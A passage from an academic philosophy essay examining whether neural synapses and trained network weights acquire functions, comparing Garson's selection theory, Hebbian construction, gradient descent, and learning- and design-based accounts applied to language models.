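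This doesn't quite follow from the story as he tells it, because the retreat synapse hasn't done anything yet. It was retained because the competing synapse caused pain. By Garson's definition, the retreat synapse would need to have caused some retreats that helped preserve it, which could well happen over further meetings with crabs.

The evidence from real animals is stronger. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel deprived kittens of sight in one eye for the first few months of life, then recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex. In normal cats about 80 per cent of these cells respond to either eye. In the deprived kittens the vast majority responded only to the eye that had stayed open, and they still did not respond to the other eye after it was reopened.

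Disuse alone does not seem to explain why the covered eye lost its connections. If it did, kittens reared in the dark should have lost the connections from both eyes, but they kept about as many cells that respond to both eyes as normal kittens did. An unused eye seems to lose its synapses only when synapses from the other eye are active, so Hubel and Wiesel inferred that the two sets compete.

Later experiments showed that the losing inputs withdraw. Antonini and Stryker found that within six or seven days of covering one eye, the nerve fibres carrying its signals were shorter and had fewer branches than those from the open eye. The synapses may compete for neurotrophic factor, a substance that the target neuron makes and that synapses need to last. In a normal brain, cells that favour the same eye cluster into bands. When experimenters supplied extra neurotrophic factor, the bands did not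 form, as one would expect if there was enough for every synapse. When they withheld it, the inputs from both eyes decayed.

Garson holds that a synapse that survives in a kitten's brain has gained a new function during the kitten's life. He says its function is to carry visual information to the rest of the brain, because doing so allowed it to displace competing synapses. Reading is a clearer case, because writing is too recent for natural selection to have shaped a brain region for it. In English speakers, a region of the visual system responds selectively to strings of letters that follow English spelling rules, and neural selection could have shaped that region within one person's childhood.

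Gerald Edelman, whose theory Darden and Cain wanted to accommodate, applied the same idea to groups of neurons. He had previously supported the selective theory of antibodies as an immunologist. In his theory of the brain, development produces a large repertoire of groups, each containing between 50 and 10,000 neurons. The groups in a repertoire have different internal wiring, but all respond to some degree to the same pattern of stimulation. When that pattern occurs, the group that responds to it most specifically becomes stronger relative to the others. Garson knows of no well-documented case of such selection among groups, and he notes that even Edelman defended the idea with evidence about synapses. But the kitten experiments support selection among synapses whether or not groups compete.

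### Construction without selection

Activity can also shape a brain without selecting among its connections. Suppose neuron A often makes neuron B fire. A may grow new branches toward B, or B may become more sensitive to A's signals. Either change strengthens the connection, and no other connection has to be weakened or eliminated. Neuroscientists call this neural construction, and some think it matters more than selection. Its best-known statement is Hebb's rule, which Donald Hebb proposed in 1949: when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the cells change so that the first becomes more likely to fire the second.

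Garson describes construction as "directed" because the brain adds connections where there is already activity. A new connection is therefore likely to be useful from the start, and there is less need to eliminate bad ones later.

Gradient descent is also directed in this sense, and it looks much more like construction than selection. In the two-weight example, one step of a simple version of Hebb's rule gives the same weights as one step of gradient descent from the same starting point. The rule raises each weight by the learning rate times its input times the output. With weights (0.5, 1.0) the output is 2.5, so the rule adds 0.1 × 1 × 2.5 = 0.25 to the first weight and 0.1 × 2 × 2.5 = 0.5 to the second, giving (0.75, 1.5).

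The two rules match at that step only because the output happens to be as large as the remaining error. At the next step, gradient descent makes a smaller change because the error has halved, while Hebb's rule makes a larger one that takes the output to 5.625, past the target of 5. Hebb's rule would keep increasing the output after that, because it doesn't use a target and strengthens whatever is already active. Gradient descent is therefore a kind of construction that uses more information, but using more information doesn't create the rivals that Garson requires.

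Garson says that construction creates no new functions and at most amplifies existing ones. His argument builds on Boorse's example of the leaking hose. Nearly every synapse that activity creates tends to perpetuate itself, because use strengthens it and a stronger synapse gets more use. If that were enough for a function, almost anything a group of neurons did would be its function, including an epileptic seizure.

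Francis Crick thought the notion of neural selection was empty for a related reason. Any theory of the brain has to explain why some synapses strengthen while others weaken, so nearly any theory could be called selectionist. Garson answers with an example of four neurons, in which A has a synapse onto C and B has a synapse onto D. A and C often fire together, so their synapse strengthens, while B and D don't, so theirs weakens. One synapse has done better than the other, but neither affected the other, so there was no selection between them, just as there would be none if they were in different people's brains.

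Garson argues that if one neuron grows many new synapses while its neighbour grows few, this isn't selection among synapses, because it doesn't help any particular synapse survive. Similarly, making friends quickly doesn't make any one friendship last longer. The neuron with more synapses may be more likely to survive, but that would be selection among neurons.

The brain often combines selection with construction. Antonini and Stryker found that fibres from a kitten's covered eye withdrew, while fibres from the open eye grew longer and more branched than in a normal kitten. So evidence of construction in a system isn't evidence against selection.

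Garson also allows that selection can occur at one level when only construction occurs at the level below. In drug addiction, for example, drugs make certain neurons release dopamine, which reinforces drug-taking over other behaviours. Drug-taking then acquires functions, one of which is to release dopamine, and Garson says this would hold even if every change at the synapses followed Hebb's rule. If he is right, showing that gradient descent merely constructs a network's weights would not show that the network's behaviours lack functions, because that would depend on whether the behaviours had rivals.

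### Rocks in a heap and rocks in a tumbler

Kingsbury's hard rocks lasted longer than the soft ones because they were hard, so Garson needs to explain why resisting the waves isn't the function of their hardness. He answers that functions arise only in populations, and that things form a population only if they affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. The rocks on the beach are close together, but they aren't a population because how fast one erodes makes no difference to the others.

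Neander suggested a harder case to Garson. Suppose the rocks are in a heap and affect one another, because the waves rub them together and the hard rocks help wear down the soft ones. Garson responded with a measure called linkage, which he took from the philosopher John Matthewson. Linkage is the number of pairs that affect each other divided by the number of possible pairs. In a flat pyramid of ten rocks, with rows of four, three, two and one, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, so the linkage is 0.4. Garson suggested that a real population needs a higher score, or that a group with a low score is only slightly like a population.

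By the same measure, a large brain region scores far lower than the heap. Garson estimates a score of roughly 0.08 for one part of the hippocampus, where 250,000 neurons each contact 10,000 others. He accepts this because he doesn't think the whole region is a population. In newborn rats, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, but two weeks later only one still does. The relevant population is the handful of synapses on one fibre. Only one can remain, so its success means the others fail, and the linkage is nearly perfect.

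Linkage doesn't solve the problem. Roloff points out that all the rocks in a heap of three can touch one another, which gives a score of 1. Brandon Conley proposed the case of a machine that shakes a container of rocks until the soft ones are dust. Peter Schulte (*Analysis*, 2021) imagined rocks smashing into one another as they roll down a mountain. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), Garson concedes that such examples defeat his earlier answer.

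Garson could have accepted that rocks have functions and called the result uninteresting, as Pierrick Bourrat recommended. He refuses because he thinks his definition, though theoretical like Millikan's, should broadly fit how biologists use the word "function". Biologists don't think that something has gone wrong with a rock when it erodes, so a theory that implies otherwise has probably picked out the wrong kind of thing.

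### Sharing a resource

Schulte himself proposed that a population needs competition, meaning that one member harms another's chances by doing what improves its own. If two mice run for the same pellet of food, the faster one gains what the slower one loses. By contrast, a hard rock that grinds down a soft one gains nothing and wears away a little itself.

Garson thinks this is nearly right but still too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it harms other animals in the course of helping itself, yet it isn't competing with them. Competitors need something to compete over. He also sees no reason to leave out cooperation, since animals can help one another to reach the water as well as get in the way. In his revised theory, a population is a collection of individuals that meets all of these conditions:

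- they are of the same type;
- they use some common resource;
- by using it, they affect one another's ability to use it;
- in that way they affect one another's chances of persisting, surviving or reproducing.

Synapses that need the same neurotrophic factor each use something the others need, whereas rocks in a tumbler only chip pieces off one another.

Bourrat objected that Garson's choice of interacting populations was arbitrary, because biologists use the word "population" in several ways. They speak of the wolf population of Idaho without supposing that every wolf there affects the others. Garson replies that functions are supposed to be real features of the world that don't depend on anyone's interests. An investigator can draw the boundary of a region anywhere, but whether two animals affect each other is a fact about the animals. This is a good reason to define populations by interaction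 rather than by region, but not to require shared resources as well, because the grinding of rocks in a tumbler is just as real as competition for food. The resource condition is justified only if it sorts the cases correctly.

It probably doesn't sort all of them. Suppose a beach has a single sheltered hollow, and a pebble that happens to fit it rolls in and keeps the others out. The pebble lasts longer because its shape lets it occupy a space that would have protected another pebble. Garson could say that a pebble doesn't *use* a hollow, but he would then have to explain what using something is without assuming that the user has functions.

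Clay crystals raise a similar doubt. Mark Bedau argued in 1991 that they could undergo something like natural selection, including copying. Garson cites them against Conley, who wants to restore the copying requirement. Garson has a fair point that requiring copying doesn't exclude every unwanted case. But crystals growing in the same solution use up the same dissolved minerals, so his new condition may not exclude them either.

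Garson's theory may also wrongly exclude a case described by Richard Lewontin, in which two strains of bacteria grow in a test tube with unlimited food. One strain divides faster and becomes more common, and most biologists would call this natural selection. But neither strain affects the other, so by Garson's standard they don't form a population. Garson acknowledged in 2012 that this is a drawback of defining populations by interaction. His theory therefore excludes some functions that the traditional theory recognises, as well as adding others.

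Garson needs something like the condition about type because crabs and birds may feed on the same prey without being members of one population. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues from community ecology that the condition fails, and that on one reading it is arbitrary. Biologists can appeal to species when they sort animals into types, but it is harder to say what makes two synapses, or two habits, the same type.

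Roloff raised a related difficulty before Garson revised the theory. The two synapses in the octopus affect each other, but their survival also depends on the octopus, which competes with other octopuses that have synapses of their own, so it is unclear why the population should be just those two. The resource condition helps, because synapses in different animals don't draw on the same target neuron. But it doesn't pick out a unique population. All the neurons in a brain share a blood supply, so which items count as rivals depends on which resource is specified.

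Roloff also argues that retention and reproduction explain different things. Natural selection can spread a trait through a population, whereas retention alone can only remove members from it. A surviving synapse also keeps nearly all its properties, so the individual has survived rather than a particular trait. Roloff concludes that functions acquired in this way are marginal at best.

Neither difference seems decisive. On Garson's definition, a synapse's function is the activity that caused it to survive, and its other properties can persist without being functions. Retention can't spread a trait, but it does explain why a particular synapse is still there, which is very close to what Wright originally asked. Other philosophers of biology have been more favourable to Garson. Dussault and Bouchard, who consider how the theory applies to ecology, call his case against the traditional version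 strong.

Garson reports Harriet Fagerberg's objection that the generalized theory can give one trait conflicting functions. An antibody might have the evolved function of attacking foreign particles and, after selection within one person's body, the function of attacking that person's healthy tissue. Garson accepts that this can happen and finds it interesting. He adds that the traditional theory also allows this, because natural selection acts at several levels. Among water striders, for instance, it may favour sexual aggression at the level of individuals but select against it at the level of groups.

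That is an adequate defence against someone who prefers the traditional theory, but it is less help to someone who wants a single answer to whether the antibody has malfunctioned, because the answer depends on which history one has in mind.

### What a trained network would need

Garson presents his theory as one about biological functions, and his 2012 definition required a *biological* population, which, taken literally, would exclude artificial networks. His 2024 definition omits the word, and he now suggests that the theory may cover some social institutions. His argument against requiring copying is also a reason not to require biology, since the explanation of why a part has survived does not depend on what the part is made of.

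Suppose, then, that the theory can apply to networks. Training would give a part of a network a function only if all of the following were true:

1. **There were actual rivals.** The part belonged to a collection of items of the same type, whether these were weights, circuits, behaviours or whole networks. Values that a weight might have taken, but never did, are not members of a collection.
2. **The rivals shared something.** They used a common resource, and each one's use of it affected how well the others could use it.
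3. **Some lasted and others didn't.** Through its effect on the resource, each item affected the others' chances of lasting or being copied, and the part in question did better than at least some of them. The octopus example suggests that Garson would count a rival that training had greatly weakened, as well as one that it had removed.
4. **The part's own activity made the difference.** It did better because of something it did during training, and that activity is its function. Anything else it did is a side effect.

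The kitten experiments suggest that one could test for rivalry by silencing one part of a network during training and seeing whether another part fares differently. If it fares the same, the two are not rivals, and training was only construction for those two parts. Construction in a brain can still amplify functions that evolution supplied, but a new network's weights start out random, so there would be no earlier functions to amplify.

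## The view that learning or design gives functions without selection

Kingsbury and Garson disagree about whether functions require copying, but both think functions require rivals, and it is doubtful that gradient descent supplies any. Two other accounts don't require rivals. On the first, learning can give a thing a function even if learning isn't a kind of selection. On the second, a network's weights inherit a function from the training program, because people made that program for a purpose. On either account, a grid in AlexNet could have the function of detecting edges without having outperformed another grid.

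### Recruiting a state for what it indicates

Fred Dretske gave the learning account an influential form in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He starts with the idea that one thing indicates another if it reliably correlates with it, as the number of rings in a tree trunk correlates with the tree's age. Indicating something isn't yet a function, because a state can correlate with something without being supposed to. Dretske thinks indicating becomes the state's function when learning recruits the state, that is, when learning makes it cause a movement because of what it indicates.

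Suppose a jay eats a poisonous butterfly and vomits. A state of the jay's brain already occurred whenever it saw butterflies of that kind, and afterwards this state makes the jay turn away. Learning connected this state, rather than another, to turning away because it indicated the poisonous butterflies. Indicating them is now its function. If the state also occurs when the jay sees a harmless butterfly with similar wings, the state has failed at that function and the jay has made a mistake.

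Like Sober, Dretske held that natural selection doesn't explain why an individual has its traits. He thought learning could provide such an explanation, because what a jay has learned depends on what its own brain states indicated.

Gradient descent can do something very similar. Suppose we train a fresh two-weight network on four examples at once. Each input is either 1 or −1, and the examples cover all four combinations. The target always equals the first input, so the second input carries no information about it. The slope for each weight is now the error times that weight's input, averaged over the four examples.

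With both weights at 0, the output is always 0, so the error is −1 when the first input is 1 and 1 when the first input is −1. Multiplying the error by the first input gives −1 every time, so the slope for w1 is −1. Multiplying it by the second input gives −1 twice and 1 twice, so the slope for w2 is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 rises to 0.1, then to 0.19, and approaches 1, while w2 stays at 0.

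Training has given the first input control over the output because of what that input indicates. Recruitment in this sense doesn't require competition between inputs, since w1 would have changed by the same amounts if the second input had not existed.

The example is easier than most real cases because the first input indicated the answer before training began, just as the jay's brain state already indicated the butterflies. AlexNet started with no edge detectors, so training had to create them as well as connect them to the output. Dretske's account fits the way training connects detectors to the output better than the way it creates them.

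### Three ways for a feature to last

Nicholas Shea's account, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), covers both, because it asks only what made a disposition persist. As Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, summarises it, three kinds of process can stabilise a disposition, such as an animal's disposition to get food:

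- natural selection, if animals without the disposition leave fewer descendants;
- learning from feedback, if a mechanism in the animal reinforces behaviour that has led to food;
- contribution to survival, if getting food keeps this animal alive, and its dispositions along with it.

Any one of these is enough, so learning doesn't have to resemble natural selection. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition that now produces it. For example, a frog snaps at small black flying things. The habit persisted because those things were usually flies, or at least nutritious, not because they were small and black. So a frog that catches a flying speck of dirt has failed, even though it behaved as frogs normally do.

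The two-weight network from the first section, with its single target of 5, fits this account almost literally. Its weights change as long as the output is wrong and stop changing once it is right. A separate difficulty is whether the network's past outputs explain its weights, or only a calculation about those outputs does.

Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, also argues that learning can produce new functions, but on narrower grounds. He agrees with Kingsbury that many kinds of learning, including learning a language, are not selection, but argues that operant conditioning, which taught Kingsbury's pigeon to peck, meets Hull, Langman and Glenn's definition. The behaviours it selects therefore get new functions in the ordinary way. Artiga thus supports Shea's conclusion but not his reasoning, and if gradient descent isn't selection, his argument doesn't show that it produces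 functions.

Artiga's answer to an objection is more useful for networks. Carolyn Price had argued that if learning determined what an animal is supposed to do, an animal could never learn the wrong thing. Artiga imagines two mice. Frederick eats aconite, which is toxic, gets sick and avoids it afterwards. Natasha eats blackberries one morning after acid rain has fallen on them, gets sick and avoids blackberries afterwards, although they are the most nutritious fruit in her diet. Both mice learned by the same process, but Natasha learned the wrong thing.

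Artiga explains this by giving the learning mechanism two functions, both of which come from natural selection. One is to follow the rule that if eating something makes you sick, you avoid whatever smells like it. The other is to avoid poison, which is the benefit that following the rule provided. Natasha's mechanism performed the first function but not the second.

Inherited functions fully determine what both mice are supposed to do. But Artiga thinks that a rat that learns to press a lever when a light comes on is different, because levers and lights played no part in the evolution of rats. The rat inherited only a very general rule, to do whatever gets reinforced, which Artiga says amounts to a rule for acquiring new functions. The rat's own history then determines that it is supposed to press the lever. It can still mislearn, if pressing the lever is bad for it. So a learned function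 can be new and still be judged by an older one, and the same may be true of the functions a training program produces.

### What language models learned to do

Philosophers who write about large language models usually appeal to functions to explain meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether the internal states of a model trained only on text could be about anything outside the text. They think this requires the states to carry information about the world, as smoke does about fire, and to have a history that gives them the function of carrying it. Without that function, on their view, the states could never be wrong. Neurons in the visual cortex, for instance, have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent when they fire and no edge is present.

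Natural selection supplies the history for the neurons. Coelho Mollo and Millière say it is "less clear" whether language models undergo the relevant kind of selection. They reply that models undergo it at least as much as other artefacts do, since people make many choices in designing and building them. They also suggest, citing Shea, that learning alone may be enough.

They then ask what functions training could provide. The immediate function in next-word pretraining is to predict the next word, which concerns only language. They find a function that concerns the world in a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by criteria that include truthfulness, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that the second network rates highly. On their account, a model with this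 history has the function of producing true statements, so it fails when it produces a false one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that a model can acquire such a function from a prompt, such as one that gives a few colour names with their numerical codes and asks for another. This is hard to fit into Shea's account, because the prompt doesn't change the weights and, as they acknowledge, nothing learned this way persists afterwards. A disposition that lasts only as long as a prompt hasn't been stabilised, although one could say that the prompter's request sets a standard for the answer.

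Williams uses training history more systematically, to settle which task a model is performing. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and nobody retrains the model. It still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This is now a mistake if the model's task is to name capitals, but it is still right if the task is to give the most probable next word, because most people would write "Warsaw".

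The model's behaviour can't decide between the two descriptions, because it is the same in either case, but Williams thinks the model's training does decide between them. Pretraining would reinforce the most probable continuation even if it were false, whereas human feedback discourages false answers because they are false. So "Warsaw" would be a success for a model that had only been pretrained, but it could be a failure for one that people had also trained to tell the truth.

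This affects how to interpret experiments. In 2023, Chen and colleagues measured the internal activity that two language models produced when given the name of a city, and found directions in it that correlated with latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activity away from the values that matched the city's real position, the models became much worse at naming its country. By Williams's account, this apparent evidence that the models use a map of the world is incomplete. The experimenters scored the answers by geographical truth, but both models had only been pretrained, and he argues that the answers should have been scored by probability because that is what pretraining had made these models for. The experimenters would also have needed to compare the effects of disturbing the activity's match with geography and disturbing a match with patterns of words.

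Human feedback may not reward truth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that it directs a model's representations toward human *beliefs*, as people express them in text and in their ratings. If most raters wrongly think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, "Sydney" gets the higher rating and training reinforces it. Raters may usually be right, just as small black things are usually flies, and "Canberra" may usually win because it is true. But the frog gets no nourishment from dirt that looks like a fly, whereas the model gets its reward for any answer the raters believe. So the reinforcer is closer to approval than to truth, at least on questions that raters often get wrong.

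In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that human feedback could decide whether a model's states mean anything, because it is a relatively marginal procedure and pretraining produces nearly all of the model's impressive abilities. But a small event in a thing's history can change what it is for. Artiga notes that a mouse usually learns to avoid a food after one bad meal, and nobody would discount that learning because it was brief.

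Grindrod's objection is about meaning. He agrees that pretraining gives a model no function concerning the world, and supports this by imagining a model trained on an invented language whose words refer to nothing. That model could predict the next word just as well. If learning gives functions at all, the model would still have the function of predicting words. So one can accept his objection and still hold that circuits in a pretrained model have functions.

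In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière restated their argument. They now say that a state needs "a suitable history of selection", which evolution, learning or training can supply. In 2023 they had suggested that learning might be enough without selection. The change hardly affects their conclusions about language models, but it opens their argument to the objection that gradient descent has no competing options to select from. The earlier version was safer, provided there is some reason to count learning as a source of functions besides its usefulness for this argument.

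### Shea's list and the gas hose

Shea's list of three processes looks arbitrary unless they have something in common. Williams says that each determines which dispositions persist. But this is close to saying that a thing is there because of its effects, which is clause (a) of Wright's formula, and Boorse's counterexample of the leaking hose satisfies that clause. Shea therefore needs a criterion that is narrower than this common feature and doesn't just repeat the list.

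The leak raises a problem for the third process, contribution to survival, but not for natural selection or learning, which played no part in it. The leak survives because its gas knocks out the scientist, so if a leaking hose counts as a system that can contribute to its own survival, letting out gas is the leak's function.

Shea adds a condition that may help. He requires a system to produce the outcome robustly, that is, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. A frog can catch flies from many positions and in different weather, whereas the leak gassed one scientist only once. But suppose the laboratory sends a new technician every morning, from a different direction and with different tools, and the gas knocks each of them out. The outcome is now fairly robust, but it is still absurd to say that the leak is for anything. One could reply that a leak doesn't respond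 to inputs, but it is unclear why a technician's approach isn't an input.

Restricting the third process to living things would be simpler and would exclude the leak, but the restriction needs a reason. An obvious one is that living things have parts that natural selection has already fitted to keep them alive. If that is the reason, survival would no longer be an independent source of functions.

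Shea can defend the list differently, by pointing to what it explains. Some systems reliably reach certain outcomes in changing conditions because their internal states match the world around them. This would be an extraordinary coincidence without a history that favoured those outcomes, and the three processes are the ones that in fact produce such systems. The leak has no internal states that match anything, which is a good reason for Shea's account of representation to leave it out. This defence helps less with function in general, because a heart pumps without representing anything.

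Networks need only the second process, learning from feedback, which is easier to defend by itself. Garson denied that neural construction produces functions because the synapses that activity creates tend to perpetuate themselves. Weights under gradient descent don't behave that way. If w1 and w2 in the network with target 5 start at (2, 4), the output is 10, and the first step of gradient descent lowers them to (1.5, 3), whereas Hebb's rule would raise them. A feature can perpetuate itself under Hebb's rule by being active, but under gradient descent it can do so only by helping to make the error small. So Garson's objection to construction doesn't apply to gradient descent.

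The difference suggests defining learning from feedback as a process that compares what a thing does with some standard and then changes the thing to bring it closer to that standard. This excludes the leak, because nothing compares its output with anything, and also a river that wears its own channel deeper, because the river isn't correcting an error. Both exclusions follow from the definition without an ad hoc condition.

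But the definition includes a standard, and it matters where that standard comes from. Williams describes learning as reinforcing behaviours that lead to outcomes of "high value". Food has a high value for a rat because of the rat's evolution. The two-weight network has 5 as its target because someone typed it in. A defender of the learning account can say that the origin doesn't matter, since the weights would have moved in the same way if a fault in the computer's memory had supplied the 5. That seems right as a description of the process, but it is less clear that a network trained toward an accidental number is *supposed* to produce it. Anyone who doubts that it is will want to trace the network's function back to something that already had a function.

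### What the training program passes on

Millikan's theory allows for this, because a product can have a derived proper function, which it inherits from the mechanism that made it, even if nothing like it has existed before. The standard example is a chameleon. As Artiga explains, the mechanism in its skin has the function of matching the skin to whatever the chameleon is sitting on. This matching hid earlier chameleons from predators, which is why chameleons still have the mechanism. If a chameleon sits on a cloth with a pattern that no chameleon has ever encountered, its skin may take on a new pattern. Natural selection never favoured that new pattern, but the pattern still has the function of matching the cloth and thereby hiding the chameleon.

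A training program also has a function in the form of a rule, which is to produce weights with a low loss on whatever examples it receives. Given the input (1, 2), it produces weights close to (1, 2) if the target is 5, and weights close to (2, 4) if the target is 10. The latter weights have the derived function of giving 10 for this input, even if nobody has ever trained a network to (2, 4) before. They need not be copies of earlier weights or have had rivals.

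Kingsbury's argument about the can opener shows that functions don't always pass from parts to wholes, and one might also doubt that they pass from wholes to parts. The chameleon suggests that they can. Its mechanism colours each patch of skin separately to match what lies under it, so each patch inherits its own function. Backpropagation likewise calculates a slope for every weight. A grid in AlexNet has its weights because the program moved each of them to reduce the loss, and if they reduced it by responding to edges, the grid has the derived function of responding to edges.

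Not everything in a network would inherit a function in this way. Suppose the second input is 0 in every training example. The slope for w2 is then always 0, so if w2 starts at 0.7, it will still be 0.7 at the end. The program produced the network, but it didn't give w2 that value, so the value has no derived function. This result is sensible, but it depends on the details of training.

Inheritance requires the training program to have a function. The program gets one most obviously from the people who wrote it to train networks, but it also gets one from selection among training programs. Engineers have copied gradient descent from one program to another for decades because it lowers losses, and have dropped many methods that worked less well. Present training programs therefore meet Millikan's original conditions fairly easily, since they are copies of earlier programs and exist partly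 because those programs lowered losses. A network's derived function could then rest on selection among training programs, even if training a network involves no selection.

A language model's words may also inherit functions from human language use. Grindrod applies Millikan's theory of language, on which a word persists because speakers and hearers both benefit from its having a regular effect. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand hasn't used those words, because their usefulness played no part in producing the marks. A language model produces a word because of how people used it in the past, and they used it that way because it was useful. Grindrod concludes that the model's words belong to the same line of descent as ours and are therefore meaningful. This would give functions to the model's words but not to its circuits.

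### What the developers wanted

Artefacts such as windscreen wipers usually get their functions more simply, from their makers' intentions. AlexNet's function is to label photographs for the same reason, and it would have had that function even if its makers had written every weight by hand. If derived functions depend only on makers' intentions, a network's training history adds nothing to them.

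A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post expressed the worry by comparing language models to the controllers that keep a machine at a set speed or temperature. Engineers adjust a controller's settings until it guides the machine successfully, and they train a language model until its answers are good. People judge the success in both cases, and the commenter asked whether it matters that they understand the controller but barely understand the model.

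The difference between design and learning matters for the functions of a network's parts. An engineer can say what each setting in the controller is for, because he chose it for that purpose. But nobody chose the grids in AlexNet, and its makers had intentions only for the whole network and the program that trained it. If functions came only from intentions, the grids would either have no functions or all have the same one, to help label photographs. Only what happened in training could give one grid the function of detecting vertical edges and another the function of detecting horizontal ones.

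Intentions and training can also conflict. Suppose an engineer wants a network that outputs 5 for the input (1, 2), but types 6 as the target by mistake. Training produces weights close to (1.2, 2.4), and the output is 6. If the maker's intention fixes the function, the network is for outputting 5 and has failed, but if learning fixes it, the network is for outputting 6 and has succeeded.

If the network inherits its function from the program, the answer has two stages, like the answer about Natasha. The program's rule was to lower the loss on the examples it received, and it did so. The engineer wanted following the rule to produce a network that outputs 5, and it didn't. The mistake was the typing error, and nothing is wrong with the weights or the program. This is the most informative of the three answers for someone who has to repair the network. If the mistake were in the program itself,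 such as a plus sign in place of the minus in the update rule, the program would raise the loss and so fail at its own function.

The circuit that responds to green texture, and so mislabels a cow on a beach, is a realistic version of the typing error. Responding to grass lowered the loss, so the circuit does what the program's rule made it for, but it fails to recognise cows, which is what the developers used the program for. The developers' intentions set the standard by which the circuit fails, but they can't set the one by which it succeeds, since nobody intended it to respond to grass and perhaps nobody has noticed that it does.

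Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and suggest in their post that a model's states may track features of the world for which people have no concepts, because those features helped it to predict text or earn rewards. If so, some of its circuits could have functions that its developers couldn't have described, let alone wanted. The design account is compatible with this as long as it bases functions on what the program did to the weights, and not only on what people hoped it would do. But on this account, a high loss is still a failure because the developers chose the loss, or because of the long history of copying programs that lower losses. The learning account doesn't need this background, so it is more independent of human purposes, but it must still explain the accidental 5.

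## Is a trained weight there because of what it did?

If training resembles natural selection closely enough, a network's parts could get functions in the ordinary etiological way, without inheriting them from a designer's purposes. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that the resemblance is close enough. They call training a form of artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in lowering the loss. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) groups them with Butlin and with Coelho Mollo and Millière as representatives of an influential approach, but argues for an alternative.

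One of Goldstein and Levinstein's main examples is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a second program to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity, and its error rate was 1.7 per cent. When they altered the activity for a square, the model's predictions of legal moves changed as they would if that square had changed. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the model represents the board. Teleosemantics also requires the activity to have the function of tracking the board, and they think training can supply that function because tracking helps the model to predict moves. But both experiments examined the finished model, so they are better evidence of what the activity does now than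 of why training left it there.

Goldstein and Levinstein accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection in one crucial way. Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights toward lower loss. They think this doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because both are optimization processes that provide a clear goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

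Processes that are nothing like natural selection can also have a goal and a standard for pursuing it. For the input (1, 2) and the target 5, a formula gives suitable weights directly by multiplying each input by 5 and dividing by 1² + 2². The result is (1, 2), the same weights that gradient descent approaches. The formula serves a goal, zero loss, and an arithmetic error would be an abnormal way of pursuing it. But no network runs at any point, so nothing the weights did can explain why they have these values. If a goal and a standard are enough for functions, these weights have functions too, but they get them from the purpose of the formula, as on the design account, so the comparison with natural selection adds nothing to the argument.

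### Does variation have to be blind?

Other writers consider the difference between random and directed change essential. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, in which people produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, then keep the ones that do. He also claimed, in a passage quoted in *Universal Selection Theory*, that such a process is fundamental to all genuine increases in knowledge.

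That chapter comes from Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles* (1995), which applies Campbell's idea to subjects as different as antibodies and computer programs. In another chapter, *Evolutionary Computing*, Cziko illustrates blind variation with a stew. A complete novice makes one pot, makes a second with a random change to the recipe, and keeps whichever recipe tastes better. Someone who knows how to cook doesn't need to do this, because they know to cook an underdone stew longer.

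In gradient descent, the error helps determine which way each weight moves. Cziko says that training a network by backpropagation involves no blind variation and no selection. He calls it the first clear example of adaptation by instruction in his book. Darden and Cain's scheme would also classify it as instruction.

A network can learn things that are not in its training labels. AlexNet's labels named the animals and objects in photographs and contained no information about how to detect edges, yet training produced edge detectors. Cziko thought instruction could only transfer knowledge that somebody already had, because the training program needs the right answer for every example. That is true of the labels but not of the edge detectors. Since instruction can produce parts that nobody specified, it is worth asking what those parts are for.

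Variation can be blind without being random. *Where Guesses Come From* (Stein and Lipton, 1989) defines variation as blind if the effects a variant would have do not influence whether it arises. Cziko's *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection* uses a looser definition, under which someone feeling for a light switch in the dark is still searching blindly until they find it, even if touching the wall has narrowed the search. A scientist's well-informed guess is also blind on this view, because the scientist can't know whether it is an improvement until they test it. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) describes an idea by its initial probability, its final usefulness and any prior knowledge of that usefulness, which suggests that blindness can be a matter of degree.

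By these standards gradient descent is directed, but the predicted effect of a step can still be wrong. For the first step of the two-weight example, multiplying each slope by the change in its weight predicts that the loss will fall by 5 × 0.5 + 10 × 1.0 = 12.5. It actually falls by 9.375, because the slopes change along the way. With the learning rate of 0.5, which makes the loss rise, the predicted fall is 62.5, five times the entire starting loss. In Cziko's looser sense such a step is partly blind, because its effect becomes clear only when the network runs again. But the program keeps the new weights whatever that effect is, so no selection follows.

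Selection can also act on variation that is not blind. Suppose a program copies the network, applies one step of gradient descent to the copy, runs both, and keeps the one with the lower loss. The program would discard the copy at a learning rate of 0.5 and keep it at 0.1. The changes are directed, but the program still selects between two networks by how well they did. Similarly, if biologists discovered that mutations for better pumping were more common than chance would predict, the heart's function would still be to pump, as long as those mutations spread because hearts with them pumped better.

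Stein and Lipton make a similar point about science. A chemist trying to explain how a compound behaves starts from explanations that worked for similar compounds, rather than guessing at random. They argue this is compatible with a selection account, because earlier trial and error produced most of the rules that guide the guesses. They compare such rules to a half-wing, which may have been useful for trapping insects long before it helped any animal fly. Gradient descent could be such a rule, since engineers kept it after trying other methods. But that history explains why the training program uses gradient descent. The chemist also still has to test the guesses that the rules suggest.

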